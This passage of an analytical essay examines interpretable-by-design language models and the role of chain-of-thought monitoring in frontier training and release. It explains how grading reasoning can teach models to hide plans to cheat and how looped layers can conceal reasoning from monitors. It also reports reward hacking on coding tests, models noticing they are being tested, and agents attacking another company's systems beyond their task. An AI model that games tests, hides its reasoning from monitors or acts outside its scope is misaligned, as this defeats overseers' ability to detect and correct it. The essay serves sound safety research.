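To train the module, Guide Labs added three terms to the objective. One rewards the model for detecting the right labelled concepts. Atlas labels passages instead of single tokens, so the training program computes the chance that a concept occurs at least once in a passage, 1 − Πₜ(1 − *k*ₜ), where *k*ₜ is the estimate at token *t*. For example, two tokens with estimates of 0.5 each give a chance of 0.75. The other two terms train the unlabelled concepts to represent what the labelled ones miss without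 duplicating them. These terms adjust only the unlabelled part of the module, not the 32 layers beneath it.

### What the remainder hides

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier version of the design that had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. When Guide Labs later compared the two versions at about 1 billion parameters, the one without a remainder did much worse. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Guessing would score 25%. Guide Labs calls the remainder a "small correction term" in its software description, but kept it because removing it hurt performance so much.

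The exact split doesn't show that Steerling uses the concepts, because the program calculates the remainder, *ε*, by subtracting the concepts from *h*, so the parts always add up to *h*. If someone replaced every concept estimate with a random number and recalculated the remainder, the split would still be exact and Steerling would still choose the same word. Guide Labs therefore had to train the model to use the concepts, partly by randomly deleting some of the remainder during training.

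According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the concepts account for 87.6% of the score on average, and 89.3% after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. But this measure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much Steerling relies on the labelled ones. In the "court" example it would be 90%, and it would still be 90% if labelled concepts contributed 0.1 and unlabelled ones 4.4.

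Researchers can try to name the unlabelled concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages. Naming these concepts is still reverse engineering, though it may be easier than interpreting an ordinary model's neurons.

Even a labelled concept can be misleading. The Guide Labs researchers give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The split would correctly show how much that concept affected the score, but a reader who trusted the name would misunderstand why. Concept bottleneck researchers call this leakage. One way to reduce it is to feed the correct labels forward during training instead of the model's own estimates, which Guide Labs did about half the time for much of the main run.

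The larger limitation is that the module explains only the last step. If the legal concept raised the score for "court", the user still doesn't know how the 32 layers identified the passage as being about law. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim a person can understand the whole model. A safety auditor looking for deception would care a great deal about those layers, since a deceptive answer could use ordinary concepts.

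### How large is the penalty?

Guide Labs' most important claim for frontier models is that the concept module raises loss only slightly and that the increase doesn't grow with scale. Its researchers tested an ordinary next-token model and a diffusion model, each with and without the module. For each of these four designs, they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget. They concluded that the module causes "a small, fixed offset" across three orders of magnitude of compute.

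The budgets they list cover a much narrower range. The last column below is a calculation from their fitted curves.

| Design | Compute budgets (operations) | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 12.9% |
| Next-token model with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ | 14.9% |
| Diffusion model | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 11.5% |
| Diffusion model with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ | 15.3% |

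The largest compute budget is about 50 times the smallest, but the ranges for models with and without the module overlap across only about a factor of ten. Steerling itself used far more compute, 7.6 × 10²², but Guide Labs compared it with other companies' models, not with an otherwise identical model without the module.

The fitted curves don't really show a fixed offset either. If the module made the loss worse by a constant percentage, the loss would fall at the same rate with or without it, but it fell faster with the module. Taken literally, this means the penalty would shrink as models grow and eventually become an advantage. But the researchers think that the smallest models exaggerate the trend. The module makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, so those models waste much of their capacity on it and improve quickly as they grow. I would therefore take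 the curves as decent evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, but not as a measurement of its size.

The offset also appears as a change in the slope of the curves, not as a compute multiplier like *k*, so a company could not use it to calculate how much the module would add to the cost of a training run. Ismail and colleagues' earlier results are closer to a fixed penalty. Using three model sizes for each type of model, they found nearly parallel curves and a modest constant penalty at equal compute.

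The best prediction of Steerling's loss from the small models was 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72. At the rate the small diffusion models with concepts improved, closing that gap would take about 1.8 times as much compute, and more if progress slows at larger sizes. The module may not have caused the gap, because Guide Labs made other mistakes in the main run. But with errors this large, the method can't distinguish a 5% penalty from a 50% one.

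The module's share of the parameters is easier to predict. It falls to about 4% in Steerling and would be under 1% in a frontier model, because the module grows in proportion to the width of the layers, while the transformer grows roughly with the width squared times the number of layers. This assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, but Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. In the current design, a million labelled concepts would add about 8 billion parameters to Steerling, doubling its size. The proportional increase would be much smaller in a frontier model, and a more compact design might need fewer parameters.

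The scaling study also leaves out the compute needed to label the text. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters, so running it on 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.4% of Steerling's training compute. A company could reuse the labels for several models trained on the same text. Despite these uncertainties, the module appears to need far less compute than weight sparsity, which OpenAI's researchers estimated would increase compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

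### Comparison with ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six ordinary models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. The company says these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for the six models. That is about 11% lower in relative terms, which roughly matches the company's claim that Steerling came within 10%. Steerling beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but scored almost 16 points below OLMo 2 7B.

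The gap was wider after instruction training, the stage that matters more for a product. Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five of the same models averaged 45.4%, which puts Steerling about 26% lower in relative terms. Guide Labs still describes this as competitive for the amount of compute.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differed in data, training methods and compute. Steerling's main run contained little mathematics or code. Guide Labs also hid too many tokens late in the run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Another 150 billion tokens of training with a better mix of data raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%. A more experienced team might have trained a better model with the same architecture.

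### Do the concepts control the output?

Guide Labs claims in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that users can suppress or amplify concepts without retraining, and that this can replace thousands of safety training examples. If the concepts drive the model's predictions, strengthening one should change what it writes.

After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. This worked poorly at first, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength they tried. Steering improved after they trained the model to respond to it. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model then rated the presence of the target concept at 1.25 and the quality of the writing at 1.06.

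Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier version. Steering therefore produced more of the concept but worse writing, and the combined scores were almost equal, at 1.15 for steering and 1.16 for prompting. The result shows that adding a direction can change the text, but the model may seldom rely on that direction otherwise.

After the release, LessWrong user simulus raised a similar doubt in *simulus shortform*. simulus described Steerling as roughly a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output, and worried that training it to match labelled concepts was a case of "The Most Forbidden Technique". The phrase refers to training a model against the tool that researchers use to inspect it, which may teach the model to produce readings that look right. In Steerling's case, the named concepts might activate at the right times without causing the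 model's decisions. simulus based this short comment on the announcement, not on a test of the model, and asked interpretability researchers to weigh in.

Three of the four interpretability measures in Guide Labs' scaling study improved with scale but are open to this objection, because they follow closely from terms in the training objective. The fourth is more informative because Guide Labs had not directly trained for it. A language model judged whether the tokens that each concept makes more likely match the concept's name. This measure also improved with scale, and Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5.

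Outsiders can download Steerling and test its concepts, but repeating the scaling study is harder because Guide Labs did not include its training code in the release. For now, the evidence that the penalty is small comes mainly from the company's evaluation of its own product.

The announcement also says that Steerling can trace its output to its training data. The technical report claims only that the system finds training passages that resemble the output, not that those passages caused it.

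### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, another interpretability company, wants to use interpretability during training without changing the architecture. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this approach intentional design. It compares ordinary training to steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, because developers find out what a model learned only after training and testing it.

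In the essay's main example, a model trains on mathematics written in pirate-speak. Ordinary training teaches it both to do mathematics and to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break down the training update into features. It scores each feature by how closely its direction matches the direction in which training is pushing the activations (the gradient), weighted by how active the feature is. The features with the highest scores indicate what the model is about to learn. A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate-speak.

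Removing the pirate directions from the update doesn't work for long, because training on the same data still reinforces pirate-speak and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says its algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the training data teaches. It admits that the pirate case is a toy example that a developer could fix with better data. The eventual aim is for a language model to read a written set of principles and decide what another model should learn from each training example.

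The most concrete result Goodfire reports is a reduction in hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. It used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect hallucinations and reward the model for avoiding them. Normally, the model could learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detected them. To prevent this, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training couldn't change the copy's internals, so it could affect the reward only by changing what it wrote. According to Goodfire, the method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe still worked on the trained model.

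This directly addresses the worry simulus raised about Steerling, although a model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy doesn't detect. Goodfire described the work as forthcoming and did not name the model, so its essay is weak evidence about whether the method would work on a frontier model. Goodfire says current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours, remove some of what a model has learned and rewire small circuits. Shaping complex behaviour is still a long-term goal.

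If a company trains a model with a probe, a good result from the same probe in a safety audit is less reassuring. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and keeping another for testing.

### What researchers did with a free hand

Guide Labs fits the organisational explanation well. Its interpretability researchers controlled the architecture, the data and the objective, and they changed all three. But people who believe in interpretable design are more likely to start a company like this, so its choices don't show what the average interpretability researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would do with the same freedom.

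Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, expect most of the early benefit to come after pretraining, when a model has already formed most of its internal structure and interpretability tools have more to work with. This gives them a scientific reason to start from a model someone else could have designed. Doing so also saves the expense of pretraining, but the essay doesn't make clear how much that mattered in their choice.

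Guide Labs' interpretability researchers set the training recipe, but they still accepted a less interpretable design for the sake of performance. They kept the remainder because the model was much worse without it. They also compressed the unlabelled concepts to save memory and computation, even though this lowered the concepts' share of the score from about 90% to 80% in a small trial. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had made a similar compromise in 2022, when they added a LayerNorm to SoLU that restored performance but probably let superposition back in.

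It is unclear whether any frontier company has adopted either approach, because these companies disclose so little about how they train their models. Goodfire's approach would be easier to adopt than Guide Labs' concept module, since a company could try it on an existing model without changing the architecture. Guide Labs says its scaling results suggest that a frontier-grade version of the module is feasible, but a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 6,600 times as much compute as training Steerling did. Guide Labs' researchers think developers could also add interpretability constraints when fine-tuning a finished model, but with weaker guarantees.

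A frontier company could learn a lot about the penalty by retraining Steerling without the concept module. The main run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $320,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. An interpretability team could probably get approval for an experiment of that size even with no say over the company's next commercial model.

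## Where safety and interpretability findings have constrained training or release

Guide Labs' researchers could redesign a model because they ran the company. At the frontier companies, the clearest case of researchers restricting how colleagues train a model concerns the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Most of the researchers involved work on safety in general. Safety teams test models for dangerous behaviour, monitor them in use and advise on releases, and they can do much of this without looking inside the network. A safety team's success in getting a rule adopted is therefore only indirect evidence of what an interpretability team could achieve.

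### Why grading the chain of thought can make it less informative

In the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, the score usually depends on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that training then shapes the chain of thought only as far as it contributes to that result. The chain of thought can therefore include things that would lose points in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. During one large training run, OpenAI had an older model, GPT-4o, read the chains of thought of its most advanced model at the time. According to *CoT Monitoring*, this monitor was much better at catching cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

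Penalising a model for planning to cheat in its chain of thought can remove the plans from the text without stopping the cheating, which leaves the company with less warning of it. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, for an average of 0.4, and cheating always passes. If a grader reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.7 whenever it finds a plan to cheat, cheating openly earns 0.3, which is less than honest work earns on average. But cheating without mentioning it still earns 1.

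Training can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. The same weights usually produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. According to Korbak and colleagues, even using a monitor to find and fix tasks that reward cheating could have this effect over many training runs, because the cheating that survives would tend to be the kind the monitor misses. OpenAI's monitoring staff make such fixes, which give them influence over training but could slowly make the monitor less effective.

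### What Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do

The paper has 41 authors, 11 of them from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI, endorsed it. The authors signed as individuals and did not commit their companies to anything. Still, few requests from interpretability researchers have had this much support from people with authority over training.

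Part of their argument concerns architecture. Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to earlier layers only through the text. If the first layer needs an intermediate result from the last layer, the model has to write a token and read it again. Long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point. People can usually read the chain of thought because models learn to write from human text, although it may not contain all the relevant reasoning. An architecture that feeds internal numbers back without turning them into text would remove the need to write the reasoning down.

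Korbak and colleagues asked companies to measure monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. They wanted companies to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and to consider those results in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might reconsider an architecture whose reasoning nobody can read, and explain the decision if it released the model anyway. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might return to an earlier version of the model.

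The researchers asked companies to weigh monitorability against other goals but set no minimum. They accepted that a company might reasonably give up a little monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much safer. They also warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

The requests about measurement have had some effect. OpenAI added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and released test data and code so that other companies could report comparable figures.

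### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tries to avoid grading models' chains of thought during training. It said in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it was "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought had affected Astra, its newest model. When OpenAI built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training runs, it found that the models grading some of the attempts had been able to read the reasoning.

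OpenAI showed its analysis to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, before publishing it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a grader with access to the model's reasoning graded 1.5% of the attempts in part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on monitorability.

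The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only there, that would be about 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements. But frontier training runs are so large that this might still teach a model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer thought something like this was plausible but unlikely, at roughly 3%. OpenAI added some of the information he had found missing, but readers still have to trust the company on several points.

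Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

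Preventing the larger error should have been easy. Redwood Research suggested checking 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of everything they received contained the reasoning, the check would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. The same check would have caught the smaller error at most 1% of the time. Redwood Research guessed that noticing the larger error would have taken a few person-hours, and building a reasonably reliable safeguard a couple of person-weeks.

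Anthropic disclosed these lapses as errors, and nobody seems to have argued for the exposure, so lack of authority doesn't explain them very well. Redwood Research suspected that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It also noted that Anthropic's own risk assessment did not rely much on the chain of thought, so protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority. An interpretability team that persuaded its company to change the training recipe could face the same problem, because someone would have to check that everyone had made the change.

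Redwood Research was also unsure how much these errors mattered. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, guessed that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that the main cause is spillover from training on answers. If he is right, a rule against grading the chain of thought removes only one of the pressures on it.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. This makes Astra a harder test of whether monitorability affects decisions about training or release.

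In the tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor may see Astra's chain of thought, its actions or both. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

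Monitors that read only Astra's chain of thought scored lower than they did with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. With longer ones, the gap largely closed in several tests but persisted in others. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything still generally did worse.

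Two other measurements may help explain the change:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Success in following instructions about the form of its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the problems had appeared in its training data. The second row comes from OpenAI and covers chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens. OpenAI considers control over the chain of thought undesirable, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something. Astra has weakened the reassurance offered by an earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

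OpenAI does not know why Astra's control increased. It was fairly confident that grading was not the cause and "quite confident" that architectural changes were not. The increase correlated with Astra's ability to do more without written reasoning. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*, Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who now works at OpenAI, also attributed the lower monitorability to more intelligent models. If that is the cause, companies could fully comply with the rule against grading and still lose the chain of thought as a safety tool.

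OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions in tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being tested in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way. OpenAI acknowledged that the same awareness limits what its own results can show.

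The measurements had some effect. Customers and other companies learned from the system card about a serious weakness in a flagship product, and OpenAI said it was trying to reverse the trend. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research programme. It also promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave safely in unfamiliar situations, but did not specify the limit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Astra came to it, or whether a worse result would have delayed the release.

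### Looped layers in Astra

Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had changed part of Astra's architecture in a way that could hide reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, describes the method, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer. The model passes a token's numerical representation through the same block of layers several times before producing any output.

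For example, an ordinary model with 60 layers performs 60 sequential steps of computation for each token. If it runs a block of 20 of those layers four times instead of once, it performs 120 steps and can do more of its reasoning between one written token and the next. OpenAI has not published the corresponding numbers for Astra.

Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers objected to the report. According to Kahn, they said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If so, a concern about human oversight helped determine the architecture of a frontier model. The published reasons for the architectures of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 include no such concern. The researchers' account is the best evidence so far that such concerns can affect architecture.

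OpenAI's decision to restrict looping is also limited evidence of interpretability researchers' influence. The company was deciding how far to adopt a technique that makes models more efficient, not making an existing design easier to understand. Its chief scientist was among those who defended the decision, and there is no sign that an interpretability team had a veto. Outsiders cannot check how much looping OpenAI gave up.

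Critics worried more about future models. Greenblatt compared the number of loops to a dial that OpenAI could easily turn up. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* extends this concern to competitors, who might build models with more and more loops. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

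Raschka was less alarmed. He pointed out that looping does not by itself suppress the chain of thought, because it adds computation before each token just as ordinary layers do. A looped model might write fewer reasoning tokens, but so might a larger ordinary model. This is a fair objection to treating loops as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt. A company has to train a new model to add ordinary layers, whereas it may be able to add loops to a model it already has.

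Both concerns depend on how much reasoning a model can do between written tokens. Google DeepMind researchers have defined a measure of this called opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a more specific version to support the nonprofit's proposal that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. In the example above, looping roughly doubles the depth available for each token, as would doubling the number of ordinary layers. A company could publish such a figure without revealing the whole design.

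### Examining finished models

An interpretability team could also influence a release by finding something wrong inside the finished model. This was the main hope of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted a "brain scan" that would be likely to detect a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around safety rules. He compared it to how a doctor diagnoses a disease with an MRI scan, prescribes a drug and scans the patient again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic evaluates and releases its most capable models.

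In this comparison, interpretability researchers have a role in training. If a scan finds a tendency to deceive, the company should change the training and scan the model again. But the researchers would be examining a model that other people had designed, and the remedy Amodei describes is more training, not a new architecture.

Amodei could have proposed changing models to make them easier to interpret. He had helped manage the SoLU project in 2022, had far more authority over Anthropic's models than its interpretability team did, and noted that nothing in training optimises models to be legible to humans. Yet his main recommendations were more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. If he now prefers to scan finished models, it is probably not because he lacks authority. The sparse autoencoders that had replaced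 SoLU at Anthropic were one of the advances that made him optimistic.

Competition may still have affected what seemed worth proposing. Amodei thought interpretability might need another five to ten years before it could diagnose advanced models reliably, while extremely capable AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027. He hoped export controls would give the United States a lead, part of which it could use to make interpretability work. Without that lead, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible. Adopting a less efficient architecture would also reduce the lead.

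The essay's evidence that a scan could work came partly from an exercise at Anthropic. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can contribute to an audit, but not that they would find a flaw nobody had planted or that a company would delay a product because of one.

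Anthropic's interpretability researchers took part in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that the company wanted their opinion. That is more than the strongest form of the organisational explanation would predict. But a team can take part in an audit without having any power over its outcome. It would be stronger evidence of influence if Anthropic had changed a dataset, a reward or a release date because of something the researchers found inside the network.

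Interpretability methods may not yet be reliable enough to decide whether a model is released, which would give companies a scientific reason not to use them that way. Amodei's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2026, Axios quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that audits were "starting to get really hard". He thought auditors would need new techniques to keep up, such as interpretability-based ones.

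OpenAI already uses a simpler method: its monitoring includes classifiers that read a model's activations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Goodfire has used a similar classifier to train a model, whereas OpenAI uses its classifiers to detect problems as the model works. OpenAI is also investigating whether monitoring activations could replace some of the information it loses as chains of thought become less informative. This could make interpretability researchers more important to the company without giving them influence over which architecture it chooses.

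### What the constraints cost and who imposed them

Companies have accepted some expensive interruptions to their work on frontier models for safety reasons. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. However, the July findings came from observing the model's behavior, and neither decision required a new architecture.

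| Constraint | Who imposed it | Cost | Changed the architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chain of thought away from graders | OpenAI and Anthropic, with lapses | A couple of person-weeks for a basic safeguard, by Redwood Research's guess | No |
| Limit looping in Astra | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Monitor Astra whenever it uses tools | OpenAI | "Significant compute cost" | No |
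| Pause access to the long-task model | OpenAI | Delay | No |
| Hold the largest planned training run | OpenAI | Delay | No |

Architectural limits could burden a company much more than the rule against grading. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held in a frontier model, a company that refused to use loops would need 2 to 10 times as much computation to keep up. This factor is the multiplier *k*, though Astra loops only part of its network, so its savings may be smaller. Looping may also make a model harder for competitors to copy, since less of its reasoning appears as text, which gives a company another reason to accept it.

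A company can also use more computation to make its models easier to monitor, without changing their architecture. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation for each answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Unlike a change of architecture, a company can make this choice after training, and it could limit the extra computation to risky tasks.

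Sacrifices to preserve the chain of thought are easier to justify than sacrifices for most interpretability methods, because the chain of thought has already helped people work out what went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that one agent had recognised the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because its peers were doing it. Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation, said that losing the chains of thought would have greatly undermined it. Interpretability researchers would find it easier to argue for architectural sacrifices if they could point to a similar case for their own methods.

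Even people with authority over a model may be reluctant to accept these disadvantages alone. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had "no good substitute" for monitoring the chain of thought, yet his company still released Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, his colleague Micah Carroll wanted companies to agree on bounds for monitorability to avoid a race to the bottom. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Such a standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint, but Kokotajlo thought it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

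## Researchers outside the laboratories and the reasons researchers give

Researchers at universities and nonprofits have no product team to overrule them. If interpretability researchers study finished models mainly because their employers won't let them design new ones, researchers outside the frontier companies would likely spend more of their time on design. Some do, but most, like those at the companies, work on models that somebody else has trained.

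### What outside researchers work on

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey written mostly by university researchers, catalogues more than 200 papers. Nearly all of them examine or adjust parts of a trained model, such as its neurons or attention heads. The survey treats interpretable design as a future direction. It probably underrepresents work on new architectures, because the researchers searched for terms such as "Sparse Autoencoder", "Neuron" and "Circuit", which a paper about a new architecture might not use. They also did not systematically cover methods for mixtures of experts, which several academic designs use.

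Sharkey and colleagues write in their 2025 review of open problems that training a model only for performance and interpreting it afterwards "may not be optimal" if the goal is a model that is both capable and interpretable. One reason they give is that a company wouldn't have to pay for both training and decomposition if the model were easy to decompose. Most of the review's 29 authors work at nonprofits, universities and small companies, but five list Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so it isn't purely the view of outside researchers.

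The autoencoders also miss much of the information in a model's activations. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An interpretable design with the same loss would have a *k* of 10. This comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, because a company can run one alongside its product without replacing any part of it. But the information the autoencoder misses could still matter to a safety audit.

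Sharkey and colleagues also have reservations about design, mainly because earlier attempts performed poorly. They suggest a reason to study trained networks before designing new ones. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and a theory of how to divide a trained network into its natural parts might show researchers how to train networks that come "pre-carved". In the meantime, Sharkey and colleagues suggest fine-tuning existing models to make them more interpretable, which avoids the cost of training from scratch.

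*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also by university researchers, presents a more hopeful view of design. It counts a model as intrinsically interpretable if the model uses its readable parts to compute the output, so that changing them changes the answer. One example is the Backpack language model, which gives every word a fixed set of vectors for its different senses. "Bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. The model weights the senses of all the words so far, adds them up and uses the total to predict the next word. A researcher can therefore edit one sense of one word. The weakness is that a sentence's meaning is not always a sum of fixed senses.

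The survey lists several obstacles to such designs. Researchers have no accepted measure of interpretability, the constraints can limit what a model learns, and training can become more expensive or unstable. Most designs have also been tested only at small or moderate scale. The list doesn't include lack of influence over companies, but a survey of technical papers would be unlikely to cover that.

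### Two designs built on mixtures of experts

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues first tested which design choices make neurons easier to understand. The researchers, from Oxford and the National University of Singapore, trained small transformers on records of chess games because the board provides known facts to check neurons against, which ordinary text does not. For each fact, such as whether a knight is on a particular square, they found the neuron that best indicated it and scored that neuron from 0 to 1. They call the average score across all the facts coverage.

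Wider layers had better coverage. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.53, while one with 2,048 scored 0.45, even with a sparse autoencoder added to make the total size similar. Activating fewer neurons at once usually helped too, although the greatest sparsity was not always best.

A mixture of experts is both wide and sparse. A layer with eight experts of 2,048 neurons each is mathematically the same as one layer of 16,384 neurons in which only the 4,096 belonging to the two chosen experts can be active. In MoE-X, their modified mixture of experts, Yang and colleagues used ReLU as the activation function, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. They also designed a router that favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons.

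Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of a mixture of experts, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's weights as random draws from bell curves. Each neuron's weighted sum then also follows a bell curve, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an expert with *D* neurons should have about

*D* × Φ(μ/σ)

active ones, where Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that the sum is positive. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a μ/σ of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a μ/σ of −2 gives about 47. The router would prefer the second expert.

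| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Transformer with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture of experts with ReLU | Not listed | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (ReLU and the new router) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All these models use the same number of parameters for each token. The ordinary mixture of experts, which developers invented to save computation, accounts for nearly all the improvement in coverage. ReLU, an old and common activation function, accounts for most of the further improvement in reconstruction. The new router, the part that Yang and colleagues invented specifically for interpretability, adds only about 0.01 to each score. Some of the gain in coverage may come from choosing the best neuron from four times as many.

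SoLU did worse than the ordinary transformer, and Yang and colleagues concluded that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence. But their test differs considerably from Anthropic's, in which people read passages of ordinary text, so a design could do well on only one of them.

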